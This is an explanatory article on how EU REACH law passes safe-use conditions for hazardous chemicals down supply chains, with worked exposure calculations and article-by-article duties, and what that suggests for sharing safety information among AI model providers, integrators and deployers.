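# Passing safe-use conditions down the AI value chain: lessons from chemical supply chains

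## Why does safe-use information have to travel along a supply chain?

Safe-use conditions are the circumstances and precautions under which a supplier considers its product safe to use. For paint, they might include a ventilated room and a certain kind of glove. An AI model's conditions might include using it only in languages it handles reliably, or having a person check its output. The firm that can work out these conditions is often several sales away from the people who have to follow them, so every firm in between has to pass them on.

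The European Union's *REACH* (2006), short for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals, requires the manufacturer of a hazardous substance to work out how people can use it safely, and requires each supplier to pass that information along until it reaches whoever handles the substance. Firms that sell AI now form chains too. A few companies develop large general models, many more build products on them, and far more organisations use those products. The question of what these firms should have to tell one another is newer and less settled.

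In both industries, safe-use information has to move between firms because harm depends on the product's properties and on how people use it, and the firms that know about one are not the firms that know about the other.

### A solvent in a car repair shop

A chemical company might make a solvent and sell it to a paint maker. The paint maker, called a formulator in chemicals law, blends the solvent with resin and pigment and sells the paint to a car repair shop. A worker there sprays the paint onto a door panel and breathes in some of the solvent as it evaporates. Under REACH, the paint maker and the repair shop are both downstream users, meaning firms other than the manufacturer or importer that use a substance in their work. The shop is also the end user because it is last in the chain.

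Toxicologists distinguish between hazard, exposure and risk, which people tend to confuse in everyday speech. Hazard is the harm a substance can do to the body. For example, a solvent's vapour can cause headaches and dizziness, and the liquid irritates skin. Hazard is a property of the substance, so it is the same in a drum as in a spray gun. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches a person, by what route and for how long. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, given both the hazard and the exposure. A sealed drum of a very toxic substance has a large hazard but almost no risk while it stays sealed.

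A little arithmetic shows how much turns on exposure. If *G* grams of solvent evaporate each hour into a well-mixed room, and fans bring in *Q* cubic metres of fresh air each hour, the concentration in the air settles at about

$$C = G / Q.$$

Suppose the painter's work releases 200 grams an hour. In a closed garage with 500 cubic metres of fresh air an hour, the vapour settles at 400 milligrams per cubic metre. In a spray booth that moves 20,000 cubic metres an hour, it settles at 10. Suppose also that the manufacturer's toxicologists expect no harm below 200. Then the garage is at twice the safe level and the booth at a twentieth of it, with the same paint and the same painter. (A real painter stands close to the spray and breathes more than the room's average, so both figures flatter the shop.)

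The manufacturer can supply the 200-milligram threshold because it has the toxicology data, but it doesn't know what fans the shop has. The shop knows its fans and working hours but couldn't derive the threshold itself. The paint maker, which sits between them in the chain, is the only one of the three that knows how much solvent went into each litre.

They also differ in what they can do to reduce the risk. The manufacturer can run more tests, or decline to support spraying as a use. The paint maker can use less solvent or switch to a milder one. Only the shop can turn on the extraction system and make sure the painter wears a mask.

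For some substances, nobody can establish a safe level of exposure. Under the preamble to REACH, exposure to these substances should be as low as is technically and practically possible. This leaves even more to the judgment of the people handling them, who have no set level at which they can stop reducing exposure.

### Why REACH moved the work to industry

Before REACH, four main laws governed chemicals in the European Union: a 1967 directive on classifying and labelling dangerous substances, a 1976 directive on restricting them, a 1993 regulation on evaluating substances already in use, and a 1999 directive on mixtures. Public authorities were largely responsible for assessing the risks of existing substances, which took a great deal of staff and time. In the preamble to REACH, the European Union explained that it was replacing this system because national rules had diverged in ways that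 hampered the single market, and because the public and the environment needed more protection.

REACH shifted the burden of proof onto companies, as Cyprus's Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance describes it. A company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency, and may not sell it otherwise, a principle known as "no data, no market". The registrant has to generate data on the substance, use the data to assess the risks, and recommend precautions. These duties grow with the tonnage, because lawmakers treated volume as a rough indication of likely exposure.

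The preamble provides for the Agency to check every registration for completeness but only a percentage for compliance, so much of the time the system relies on firms having done their own assessments properly.

Moving risk assessment to the manufacturer also gives it a problem that public authorities had before. The manufacturer needs to know about exposure, which happens at sites it has never visited. Under REACH, information therefore has to flow in both directions. *Information in the supply chain*, from Bulgaria's Ministry of Environment and Water, says that users need to know about hazards and how to control them, and that suppliers need users to tell them how a substance is used. Manufacturers have to assess the uses for which they sell a substance and any others that their customers ask them to cover.

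The lawmakers adopted a document the trade already used to pass information down the chain, the safety data sheet, which describes a chemical's hazards and handling in 16 standard sections. For many hazardous substances, the supplier attaches exposure scenarios, which set out the conditions under which it has assessed particular uses as safe. A downstream user generally has to assess any use the supplier's sheet does not cover, unless the user already takes stricter precautions than the supplier recommends. The lawmakers call this arrangement "a chain of responsibilities" in the preamble.

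### A model in a hiring office

The AI chain begins with a foundation model, which *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines as a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model", which *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) treats as nearly equivalent. The model provider is the firm that develops such a model and makes it available. An integrator builds an AI system on someone else's model (the Act's term is "downstream provider", which also covers firms that build on their own models). A deployer is an organisation that uses the finished system in its work, though some authors call the integrator the deployer.

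Recruitment is a useful example because the Act lists it as a high-risk use. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to set out what documentation a recruitment system needs when it relies on another company's model. In their scenario, the integrator (the company that makes the recruitment software) uses the model without training it further. The system extracts structured information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into vectors (lists of numbers that a computer can compare), scores each applicant against the job, and produces a ranked shortlist. The employer's human resources staff make the final decision. The integrator is legally responsible for the finished system's compliance, even though most of the system's behaviour depends on a model that another company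 made.

Suppose the model misreads dates in Portuguese CVs far more often than in English ones. This tendency is the closest equivalent of a hazard. The equivalent of exposure is how the hiring office uses the model, including how many Portuguese CVs it processes, how much the score depends on years of experience, and whether anyone reviews applicants who weren't shortlisted. The risk is that a qualified person loses an interview. This is a serious risk for an employer in Lisbon but doesn't arise for one with no Portuguese-speaking applicants.

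The parallel is loose. The solvent's toxicity stays the same whatever the paint maker mixes it with, whereas a model's behavior depends on the instructions and tools an integrator adds. Williams and colleagues point out that downstream firms can add capabilities or weaken safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. The injured parties are also in different positions. The painter works for the end user and can at least read the tin, but a job applicant would not normally see any document from a supplier. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls such a person a recipient, meaning someone who experiences the system's action without having had any part in producing it.

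Still, knowledge is divided among the firms much as it is in the solvent case. The model provider could measure the error rate on Portuguese dates and retrain the model to reduce it, but may not know that any customer screens CVs. The integrator knows that dates feed into the score. It can test the model on real CVs, add a separate check on dates, or stop offering Portuguese, but it cannot repair the model. The employer knows who applies for its jobs and can have a recruiter read the rejected applications, but it cannot see inside either product.

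Punzi and colleagues provide a checklist for integrators, and many of its questions concern information that the integrator may have to get from the provider. They ask which languages the system supports, what information about the outside model has gone into the integrator's risk management, and what documentation the provider has supplied on how its model transforms data. Even an honest integrator can answer the last question only with what the provider has chosen, or been obliged, to disclose.

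Information also needs to travel back up the chain. Brown notes that some companies selling directly to customers, perhaps small businesses, will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk themselves. If the employer notices that Portuguese applicants keep disappearing from its shortlists, it helps to tell the integrator, who can tell the provider. That requires a channel for such reports and someone to read them.

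### How far each firm can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call this problem the accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn, but it may know nothing beyond that. Faults still pass down the chain. If a face recognition service performs badly on some groups of people, every application that relies on it inherits the weakness, and the application's developer may learn of it only when something odd happens.

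*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the same idea by modelling the chain as a directed graph, in which each node is a component, such as a model or a dataset, and each arrow is a dependency. A component's developer knows the graph only up to *m* steps back. Interactions between components further away than that are hidden from the developer, even though they may shape the product. In one example, a text recognition tool feeds a text extraction tool, whose output feeds a model that predicts candidate quality, which in turn feeds the hiring product that an employer uses. The paper also finds, in theory and by experiment, that explanations of an AI decision become less faithful as the chain they pass along gets longer or wider.

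Outsiders see little more of the supply chain than the firms do. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers and used automated searches to collect more than 13,000 public documents, from which they extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations. This is the largest attempt covered here to map who supplies whom. Its stated limitations are that public documents omit private deals and that coverage is densest around the big model providers. A mid-sized recruitment software firm and its customers are presumably among the organisations most likely to be missing.

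Cobbe and colleagues conclude from the horizon that regulation that relies on firms to manage risk is arguably unsuited to AI supply chains, because in many cases no single actor knows enough about both production and use. They base this on how cloud services work, not on a measurement of what firms know, but their argument deserves an answer because REACH relies on firms in this way.

The best answer from chemicals is that no firm in the solvent's supply chain sees the whole chain either. The manufacturer tells the paint maker how to use the solvent safely, and the paint maker tells the repair shop. Each firm needs to know only its direct suppliers and customers, so in principle the information can travel well beyond the firms that any one of them knows.

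How much it would help to pass safety information down the AI supply chain depends on why that information is missing. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why an organisation using an AI system may not know its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and a duty to pass information on would address that directly. But a supplier may also be unaware that it has created a risk, and then it has nothing to pass on until someone makes it test. Other risks arise only from the way several firms' components interact, and first appear when the customer switches the system on. A document passed down the chain helps with these risks only if problems are also reported back to suppliers.

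### Earlier comparisons with hazardous substances

People have looked to chemicals law for ideas about AI before, but seldom for ideas about passing on safe-use information. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), a post by the open-data specialist Leigh Dodds, is a self-described thought experiment based on a quick look at European and American rules. Dodds was interested in registration, the "no data, no market" principle, and the forums in which companies registering the same substance share test results and costs to avoid repeating animal experiments. Dodds imagines makers of well-defined applications, such as facial recognition, registering their systems, testing them by agreed protocols and pooling data. The post comes closest to safe-use information in suggesting that firms document safety so that users can make informed decisions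 about risk, but it does not mention safety data sheets.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites REACH, alongside American registers of drugs and nuclear materials, as a precedent for a national register of advanced AI models. Developers would report to the government. Third parties using a model would have to verify that it was registered, so its registration status would pass along the supply chain without any information on how to use it safely. TechTarget's *model card in machine learning* compares the model card, a short document that describes a model, to a material safety data sheet, in a list that also includes food labels.

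An appendix by Williams and colleagues comes closest to comparing information flows. They describe European rules that require sellers of explosives precursors to check their buyers, American rules that require producers of food additives to print adequate directions for use, and the European food law that requires each business to be able to name the firms it bought from and sold to. Based on the food additive rules, they suggest that developers of foundation models may need to set out safe operating parameters for the firms that build on those models. The appendix does not mention REACH, although REACH has required something similar of chemical manufacturers for almost twenty years.

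## How does REACH work out the conditions under which a chemical can be used safely?

Manufacturers and importers work out safe-use conditions through a chemical safety assessment, which they write up in a chemical safety report. Under *Article 14*, on reachonline.eu, a company has to do this only for substances it registers in quantities of 10 tonnes or more a year. The threshold applies to each registrant separately, so ten importers bringing in nine tonnes each could put 90 tonnes on the market without any of them having to write a report.

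*Article 138*, on reachonline.eu, required the European Commission to review whether quantities below 10 tonnes should also need an assessment, by June 2019 for most substances and by June 2014 for those that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. The threshold is still 10 tonnes. The Commission later planned a full revision of REACH but announced in April 2026 that it would not propose one, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

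### From toxicity data to a safe level

Annex I of REACH (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, 2017) sets out the steps of the assessment. The company first checks whether the substance can harm health, burn or explode, harm the environment, or persist in nature and build up in living things. If the substance meets none of the hazard criteria listed in the annex, the assessment can end there. The assessment of the repair shop's solvent would continue because the solvent irritates skin, which is one of the listed hazards.

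For health, this stage mainly produces the derived no-effect level (DNEL), the level that people's exposure should not exceed. Assessors collect animal and laboratory studies and any evidence from people. When several studies cover the same effect, assessors normally use the one that raises the most concern and must justify any other choice. They then allow for differences between species and between individuals, the severity of the effect, and the sensitivity of the people exposed.

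Toxicologists usually make these allowances by dividing. If rats showed no ill effects from breathing 2,500 milligrams of solvent per cubic metre of air, and the assessors settled on a combined safety factor of 25, the DNEL would be 100 milligrams per cubic metre. (These are hypothetical figures.)

A substance may need several DNELs. Skin contact and breathing need different ones, and consumers may need a lower one than workers, especially if the consumers include children or pregnant women. Some substances, including some that cause cancer or mutations, have no known safe level and so no DNEL. For these, the company has to argue qualitatively that its conditions of use will prevent harm. Fire and explosion have no DNEL either, so the company has to show that the likelihood and severity of an accident are negligible.

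### Describing the use and estimating exposure

The next stage requires a description of how people use the substance. REACH calls a use an identified use if a supplier intends it or if a direct customer has told the supplier about it in writing. Companies describe uses with standard codes, so that a solvent manufacturer and a paint maker mean the same thing by "spraying". PC 9a covers coatings and paints. The process codes include PROC 7 for industrial spraying, PROC 11 for spraying by professionals outside industrial sites, PROC 10 for work with a roller or brush, and PROC 8a for pouring or transferring a product in a place not set aside for that task. A small repair shop would normally count as professional use. One paint job there involves several codes, because the painter has to fill the spray gun as well as use it.

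For each task, the manufacturer describes the operational conditions, such as how long people use the substance, at what temperature, and whether they use it indoors or outdoors. It also describes the risk management measures, such as extraction ventilation, gloves or a respirator.

It then estimates how much of the substance reaches the worker. Annex I tells companies to give special consideration to representative measurements where they have them, but it also allows models. A widely used one is ECETOC TRA, short for Targeted Risk Assessment, from the European Centre for Ecotoxicology and Toxicology of Chemicals. It starts from a standard exposure for the type of task and multiplies that by a factor for each condition. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) lists the factors for version 3 of the model in *How downstream users can handle exposure scenarios* (2016). These are some of the ones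 for breathing:

| Condition | Setting and factor |
|---|---|
| Time spent on the task | Over 4 hours: 1; 1 to 4 hours: 0.6; 15 minutes to 1 hour: 0.2; under 15 minutes: 0.1 |
| Concentration in the product | Over 25%: 1; 5 to 25%: 0.6; 1 to 5%: 0.2; under 1%: 0.1 |
| General ventilation indoors | Doors and windows closed: 1; open: 0.7; mechanical ventilation: 0.3 |
| Respirator | None: 1; 90% effective: 0.1; 95% effective: 0.05 |

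The duration bands are coarse, so a painter who sprays for 65 minutes has three times the estimated exposure of one who sprays for 55. They tend to overstate exposure, though. An hour is an eighth of an eight-hour shift, but the model counts it as a fifth.

### The calculation for the solvent

Take the solvent again, with a new set of hypothetical figures. The DNEL for breathing is 100 milligrams per cubic metre, and the manufacturer estimates that a painter who sprays all day without any controls would breathe air containing 600. The manufacturer compares the two by means of the risk characterisation ratio:

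$$\text{RCR} = \frac{\text{estimated exposure}}{\text{DNEL}} = \frac{600}{100} = 6.$$

ECHA treats the risk as controlled when the ratio is below 1. (Annex I also accepts a ratio of exactly 1, where exposure equals the DNEL.) At a ratio of 6, the manufacturer can't support the use as described, so it changes something and calculates again.

Annex I gives it some choice about what to change. The manufacturer could get more toxicity data, which might justify a higher DNEL. It could look for a more precise estimate of exposure. Or it could change the conditions of use, which is the only one of these options that makes the air in the shop any cleaner. Suppose it adds extraction ventilation that removes 90% of the solvent before the painter can breathe it:

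$$600 \times (1 - 0.9) = 60, \qquad \text{RCR} = \frac{60}{100} = 0.6.$$

The ratio is no longer above 1, so the manufacturer can stop here. It writes an exposure scenario for spraying that requires extraction at least 90% effective, includes the scenario in its chemical safety report and attaches it to the safety data sheet. If the ratio had still been above 1, the manufacturer could have added a respirator, shortened the task or decided not to support spraying.

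### When the shop's conditions are different

Few workshops will match a scenario exactly. Suppose the repair shop's extraction removes only 80% of the solvent. The estimated exposure is then 120 milligrams per cubic metre and the ratio is 1.2, which is too high. But the scenario assumes a full shift of spraying, and this painter sprays for 45 minutes a day. With the model's factor of 0.2 for tasks of between 15 minutes and an hour, the sum becomes

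$$600 \times (1 - 0.8) \times 0.2 = 24, \qquad \text{RCR} = \frac{24}{100} = 0.24.$$

A shop that makes up for a weaker precaution with a shorter task can use scaling to show that its work still falls within the supplier's scenario.

Under ECHA's *Guidance for downstream users* (2014), the shop must keep the ratio below 1 and also keep its exposure no higher than the exposure under the scenario itself, which here is 60. The shop's exposure is 24, so it passes. If the painter sprayed for three hours, the factor would be 0.6 and the exposure 72. That is below the DNEL but above 60, so scaling would not bring the shop's use within the scenario.

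This looks needlessly strict, since the manufacturer itself considers 72 a safe level. ECHA explains that the manufacturer may have had reasons for its conditions that the user can't see. For example, the same worker might encounter the substance in other tasks or handle several substances during a shift.

Users can scale only if the registrant estimated exposure with a model, because measurements from one workplace don't provide a formula for adjusting the result to another. The supplier also has to state the calculation method, which conditions the user may vary, and by how much. If the safety data sheet has no scaling rules, the shop is not allowed to scale. Even with rules, simple multiplication may be accurate only for small changes, and it doesn't work for conditions that depend on one another, such as the area painted and the amount of paint.

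ECHA gives the example of a manufacturer of construction chemicals that handles a powder. Its supplier's scenario specifies 90% effective extraction for a full shift. The manufacturer's dust measurements with the extraction on and off show that its own system achieves no more than 50%, but its workers spend less than an hour on the task. It also has monitoring data showing that their exposure is below the DNEL. Under ECHA's reading, the scenario still does not cover the use as it stands. The manufacturer has to check whether its supplier has provided scaling options. If not, it has to take further action, such as making its own assessment, for which it can use the monitoring data. If scaling is available, a system that achieves the full 50% would only just pass, because half the dust for a fifth of the exposure time gives a factor of 0.1, the same as 90% extraction for a full shift.

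### What an exposure scenario contains

ECHA has published a full example, *An illustrative example of the exposure scenarios to be annexed* (2017), for a made-up substance used in paints. It has separate scenarios for mixing the substance into products, industrial coating, professional painting and consumer painting. The industrial coating scenario covers nine worker tasks, from receiving the raw material to cleaning the equipment.

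Each scenario has four parts. The title lists the tasks and their codes, and the second part gives the conditions for each task. The third reports the estimated exposures and ratios. The last is for guidance on checking whether the user is within the scenario's limits, including any scaling rules. The conditions for the two kinds of spraying show how differently a manufacturer can arrive at a ratio below 1:

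| | Industrial spraying (PROC 7) | Professional spraying (PROC 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the substance | Up to 2% | Up to 2% |
| Time per day | Up to 8 hours | Up to 8 hours |
| Extraction | At least 95% effective | None specified |
| Respirator | Advised as good practice | Required, at least 90% effective |
| Skin protection | Gloves and sleeves | Gloves and sleeves |
| Estimated concentration in air breathed | 12.5 mg/m³ | 9.46 mg/m³ |
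| Ratio for breathing | 0.506 | 0.383 |
| Ratio for skin contact | 0.245 | 0.612 |
| Combined ratio | 0.751 | 0.995 |

The manufacturer adds the ratios for breathing and skin contact because the substance can enter the body by both routes at once. For industrial spraying, extraction accounts for most of the reduction in exposure. Without it, the concentration would be twenty times higher according to the model, at 250 milligrams per cubic metre, and the ratio for breathing alone would be about 10.

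The professional scenario depends on the respirator and has almost no room for error. If the respirator stopped 80% of the substance instead of 90%, the ratio for breathing would double to 0.766 and the combined ratio would rise to about 1.38. The two estimates for breathing come from different models, ECETOC TRA for industrial spraying and a Dutch-sponsored tool called Stoffenmanager for professional spraying. The difference between 12.5 and 9.46 is therefore weak evidence of which painter is better protected.

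The scenarios separate conditions that users must follow from good-practice advice. Industrial sprayers must have the extraction, gloves and sleeves because the assessment relies on them. The respirator, coveralls and eye protection are listed under a separate heading as outside the REACH duty.

A scenario that goes to customers is shorter than the version in the chemical safety report. In the introductory note, ECHA advises registrants to leave out conditions that do not restrict the use or that the customer can't control. For instance, the professional scenario omits the flow rate of the local sewage works because a decorator can't control it. ECHA also recommends a catalogue of standard phrases, which makes translation easier and reduces misunderstandings. The resulting text gives little detail. For example, the spraying entry specifies "suitable gloves tested to EN374", a European standard,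 and the professional version refers the reader to section 8 of the safety data sheet for the type of glove.

### How much the ratio depends on assumptions

The ratio of 0.6 applies to a workplace where everyone follows the scenario, because Annex I tells the manufacturer to estimate exposure on the assumption that the recommended measures are in place. The estimate is very sensitive to this assumption, since a worker breathes whatever the extraction misses. If the extraction's effectiveness drops from 90% to 80%, the exposure doubles. If the repair shop let its filters clog until the system removed only half of the solvent, a full day's spraying would expose the painter to 300 milligrams per cubic metre, three times the DNEL.

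The shop may also have trouble telling how well its extraction works. ECHA's comment on the specimen says that a scenario should in principle describe the type of extraction. But ECETOC TRA does not distinguish between types, the comment explains, so the scenario gives only a minimum effectiveness, as a percentage. Users have to work out whether their own fan or booth achieves it, and ECHA suggests consulting technical staff, maintenance instructions or the equipment's producer.

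Training is even harder to verify. In one of ECHA's examples, a car paint manufacturer's solvent supplier specifies regular training for workers. The manufacturer can reasonably expect industrial customers to provide this training but cannot check whether small repair shops do. ECHA first suggests passing the requirement on and leaving the shops to comply. Alternatively, the manufacturer can change the paint, for example by using less solvent or making it less volatile, so that safety depends less on training. This seems better where feasible, since it doesn't depend on anyone in the shop reading the document.

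The exposure model also has weaknesses, including its estimates for spraying. ESIG (2018), the European solvents industry group, says that researchers have found ECETOC TRA's estimates conservative for several types of task, but that industrial and professional spraying are two categories where the model and field data differ. Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health made the comparison and found that the model's values may not be conservative enough for these tasks, according to petrochemistry.eu's *ESIG conducts solvents' spraying exposure study*. If real exposures in the solvent example were twice the estimate, the manufacturer's 0.6 would become 1.2 even with the extraction working perfectly.

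The model does not cover some tasks. When ECHA prepared its specimen, ECETOC TRA had no estimate for the code that covers cleaning and maintenance, so ECHA used the figures for transferring a product between containers. ECHA explains the substitution, but a user who sees only the final ratio, given to three decimal places, could easily think it is more exact than it is.

The ratio also covers only one substance, and paint often contains several solvents. Suppose a second solvent affects the nervous system in the same way as the first and also has a ratio of 0.6. Each manufacturer can correctly report that its own solvent is below 1, but if the effects add up, the painter's combined ratio is 1.2. The manufacturers may not know what else is in the tin. ECHA's guidance on mixtures gives organic solvents as an example of this problem and leaves it to the formulator to account for known combined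 effects when choosing precautions for the finished paint.

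## What must each firm in the chemical chain pass on?

The solvent's manufacturer now has an exposure scenario for spraying. The scenario has to reach the repair shop through a paint maker that receives similar documents for its other ingredients. Articles 31 to 39 of REACH set out who has to tell whom, and by when.

### The safety data sheet

*Article 31*, on reachonline.eu, requires a supplier to give its business customers a safety data sheet for any substance or mixture that meets the EU's criteria for classification as hazardous. The duty also covers substances that persist in nature and build up in living things, and those on the Candidate List, the EU's list of substances of very high concern. The supplier has to provide the sheet free, by the first delivery, and normally in an official language of the country of sale.

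The 16 sections of a safety data sheet cover the product and its supplier, hazards, ingredients, first aid, firefighting, spills, handling and storage, exposure controls and protective equipment, physical and chemical properties, stability and reactivity, toxicology, ecology, disposal, transport, regulation, and other information. Section 1 lists the identified uses and any the supplier advises against. The painter mostly needs section 8, which gives exposure limits and precautions such as ventilation and gloves. The paint maker also needs section 3 of each sheet it receives, because an ingredient it buys may itself be a mixture. A sheet with exposure scenarios attached is called an extended safety data sheet.

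The supplier must update the sheet without delay when it learns something new about the hazards or precautions, when the authorities grant or refuse an authorisation (permission to use certain substances of very high concern), or when they impose a restriction. It must then send the new version to everyone it has supplied in the previous 12 months. *Questions and Answers*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), adds that a revised sheet must carry its revision date and show what has changed. Because of the 12-month limit, the supplier does not have to send the update to a repair shop that is still using a drum of thinner it bought 14 months ago, however serious the new finding.

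Suppliers do not have to provide a safety data sheet with products sold to the general public if they give enough safety information in another form, such as on the label. A repair shop that buys paint from a retailer therefore may have to ask for the sheet it has a right to. Business customers can also ask for a sheet for some mixtures that are not classified as hazardous, such as those containing at least 1% of a hazardous ingredient.

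For products that need no safety data sheet, Article 32 requires the supplier to tell business customers about any authorisation or restriction, and to pass on any other available information they need to choose precautions. The supplier must also give the registration number of each substance concerned and follow the same rules on updates. According to ECHA, if a customer receives nothing, that should mean the suppliers have concluded that the product is not hazardous and needs no specific precautions. However, the customer cannot easily tell whether the supplier reached that conclusion or forgot to send the document.

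Inside the repair shop, the duties pass to the employer. Article 35 gives workers and their representatives access to the information that the employer received under Articles 31 and 32 about anything the workers use or may encounter at work. Access is of limited help to a painter who can't interpret the documents. According to *Safety data sheet*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), the employer also has to take the sheet's precautions into account when assessing workplace hazards.

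Article 36 requires every firm in the chain to keep the information it needs for its REACH duties. The firm must keep it for at least ten years after it last made, imported, supplied or used the product, though some occupational cancers take longer to appear.

### Checking the sheet on arrival

Article 37 requires a downstream user to identify and apply suitable precautions. Article 39 gives it 12 months to comply, starting when it receives a safety data sheet with the substance's registration number. The user first looks for its use in section 1 of the sheet and in the titles of the exposure scenarios. It then checks whether the scenarios cover each of its tasks and compares their conditions with its own.

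A use can fail this check over a detail. In one of ECHA's examples, a company applies fire-resistant coatings on construction sites and in its workshop. The scenario it receives covers manual coating outdoors for more than four hours a day and requires no ventilation or masks. The company can keep coating outdoors, but the scenario does not cover its workshop. The company has to ask whether the supplier left out indoor work by mistake or decided not to support it.

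Sometimes the sheet arrives without any scenarios. The 12-month period still starts, so ECHA recommends formally asking the supplier why and keeping a record of the request. A user that buys the same solvent from two manufacturers may receive two scenarios with different conditions. Meeting the stricter one satisfies both. If the user meets only the more lenient one, a competent person should confirm that the substance and use are the same and that the less strict precautions are enough, and should write down why.

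According to the *REACH Practical Guide on Safe Use Information for Mixtures under REACH* (2024), from the European and German chemical industry associations (Cefic and VCI), formulators must check their own uses, but checking their customers' uses is only a recommendation. In another of ECHA's examples, a formulator's volatile solvent comes with a scenario that covers only closed systems. The formulator uses closed equipment but isn't sure whether its customers do. It must tell them that the scenario supports only closed systems, and each customer is then responsible for checking its own workplace.

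If everything matches, the user records the check and has nothing more to do under this part of REACH.

### When a use is not covered

The user can respond in several ways. Under Article 37(2), it can describe its use to the supplier in writing and ask for it to become an identified use. The description must include enough detail for an assessment, such as the task, its duration, the concentration of the substance, and the ventilation, gloves and masks the workers have. Firms often do this collectively through a trade association, which gathers information on its members' working conditions and publishes a standard description. ECHA considers this efficient, and it saves individual firms from revealing confidential details of their processes.

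A distributor must forward a request to its own supplier without delay. A paint maker can forward the request or handle it itself. For a substance that is already registered, the supplier must assess the use within a month of the request or before its next delivery, whichever is later. It can refuse to support the use on health or environmental grounds, but must give the user and ECHA its reasons in writing. The user can dispute the refusal, for instance by pointing out that the supplier did not know about the user's spray booth.

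The user can also change its practice to match the scenario. It then works under conditions that have been assessed, but it may have to buy new extraction equipment, and ECHA acknowledges that some of the extra precautions may be stricter than the work needs. Alternatively, the user can find a supplier whose scenario already covers the use. It can also replace the substance or the process, but it then has to check that the replacement is safer and that the replacement's scenario covers the work.

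Finally, the user can write its own chemical safety report. Under reachonline.eu's *Annex XII*, the user writes a new exposure scenario describing the conditions of the use its supplier did not cover, decides whether to accept the supplier's hazard assessment, and then calculates the risk as a registrant would. A repair shop could accept the manufacturer's limit of 100 milligrams per cubic metre and estimate exposure in its own booth. This is much less work than a full assessment, but the shop still needs someone who knows how to use an exposure model. The user must also declare in the report that it has implemented the precautions and passed them on to any customers whose uses the report covers.

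Article 37(4) exempts a user from writing a report in six cases:

- The supplier did not have to provide a safety data sheet.
- The supplier did not have to write a chemical safety report, for instance because it registers less than 10 tonnes a year.
- The user gets through less than one tonne of the substance or mixture a year in total.
- The user already applies conditions at least as strict as those in the scenario.
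- The substance is present in a mixture below certain concentrations.
- The user is developing a product or process, and controls the risks as workplace and environmental law require.

Many small repair shops would qualify for the exemption because they use less than a tonne a year. Suppose this shop uses 600 kilograms of paint a year, including 120 kilograms of the solvent. If the manufacturer's scenario doesn't cover its spraying, neither firm has to produce a REACH assessment of that use. The shop must still choose and apply suitable precautions, and it has separate duties under workplace safety law. The exemption is sensible for a business with no toxicologist, but it leaves the shop to decide which precautions are suitable without guidance from the manufacturer.

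The user may also have to notify ECHA under Article 38, normally within six months of receiving the registration number. The notification gives the user, the substance, the supplier and a brief description of the use. Whether the user has to send it depends on two quantities:

| Total use of the substance per year | Uncovered use per year | Own safety report? | Notify ECHA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 tonne | Any amount | No | Yes |
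| More than 1 tonne | More than 1 tonne | Yes | Yes |
| More than 1 tonne | Less than 1 tonne | Yes | No |

This has an odd result, which ECHA's own examples illustrate. A firm uses 5 tonnes of a substance, mostly for dipping, but sprays 0.8 tonnes in a way that the scenario does not cover. It has to write a safety report but does not have to notify ECHA. Another firm uses only 0.8 tonnes in total and sprays all of it outside the scenario. It does not have to write a report, but it does have to notify ECHA. (Development work that relies on its own exemption also requires a notification once it reaches one tonne a year.)

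A firm that has to write a report keeps it up to date and available to inspectors but does not send it to ECHA. The agency receives only the short description unless an inspector visits and asks for more. A firm that uses at least one tonne of a substance also has to tell ECHA if it classifies the substance's hazards differently from all of its suppliers.

### Reporting problems to the supplier

Article 34 requires everyone in the chain to report new information about hazards to the next firm up, whatever the use. They must also report any information that casts doubt on the precautions in a safety data sheet, but only for identified uses. If the painter gets headaches and dizzy spells even though the shop has followed the scenario, the shop should report this to whoever sold it the paint.

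Overcautious advice also counts, such as ECHA's examples of full-arm gauntlets for a substance without acute effects and a gas scrubber for a substance that doesn't evaporate. ECHA also describes a supplier that recommends burning the waste gas from a mixture containing metals. Burning destroys organic compounds but leaves the metals, so a user who knows the process can see that the precaution will fail.

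REACH does not define "new" information or set a deadline for reporting it. In ECHA's view, the information should be relevant, well supported, absent from public sources, and capable of affecting how people manage the risk. A user can first send only the result and negotiate over the full study later. The user reports to its immediate supplier, even if that supplier isn't the registrant, and the supplier must pass new hazard information up in turn. The shop's report may therefore go through a distributor and the paint maker before it reaches the solvent manufacturer. These firms do not have to report the information to ECHA.

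The supplier should review its assessment when a report arrives, but it does not have to agree. According to ECHA, it may revise its recommendations, argue that they are still right, decide that redoing the assessment would be too burdensome, or advise against the use. The last possibility gives users a reason not to report problems, because a shop that does could lose its supplier's support for spraying and have to find another way to comply.

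### Several ingredients in one tin

The scenarios so far have mostly involved single substances, but most end users buy mixtures. The paint maker may receive extended safety data sheets for a dozen ingredients, each with its own format, uses and precautions. If one of its suppliers is also a formulator, that supplier will already have combined some of this information. An ingredient can pass through several formulators before it reaches the shop.

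Article 31(7) of REACH requires a formulator to include the relevant exposure scenarios, and other relevant information from its suppliers, when it compiles its own safety data sheet. Cefic and VCI describe three ways to include this information. REACH does not require anyone to write an exposure scenario for the mixture, as Britain's Chemical Industries Association (CIA) notes.

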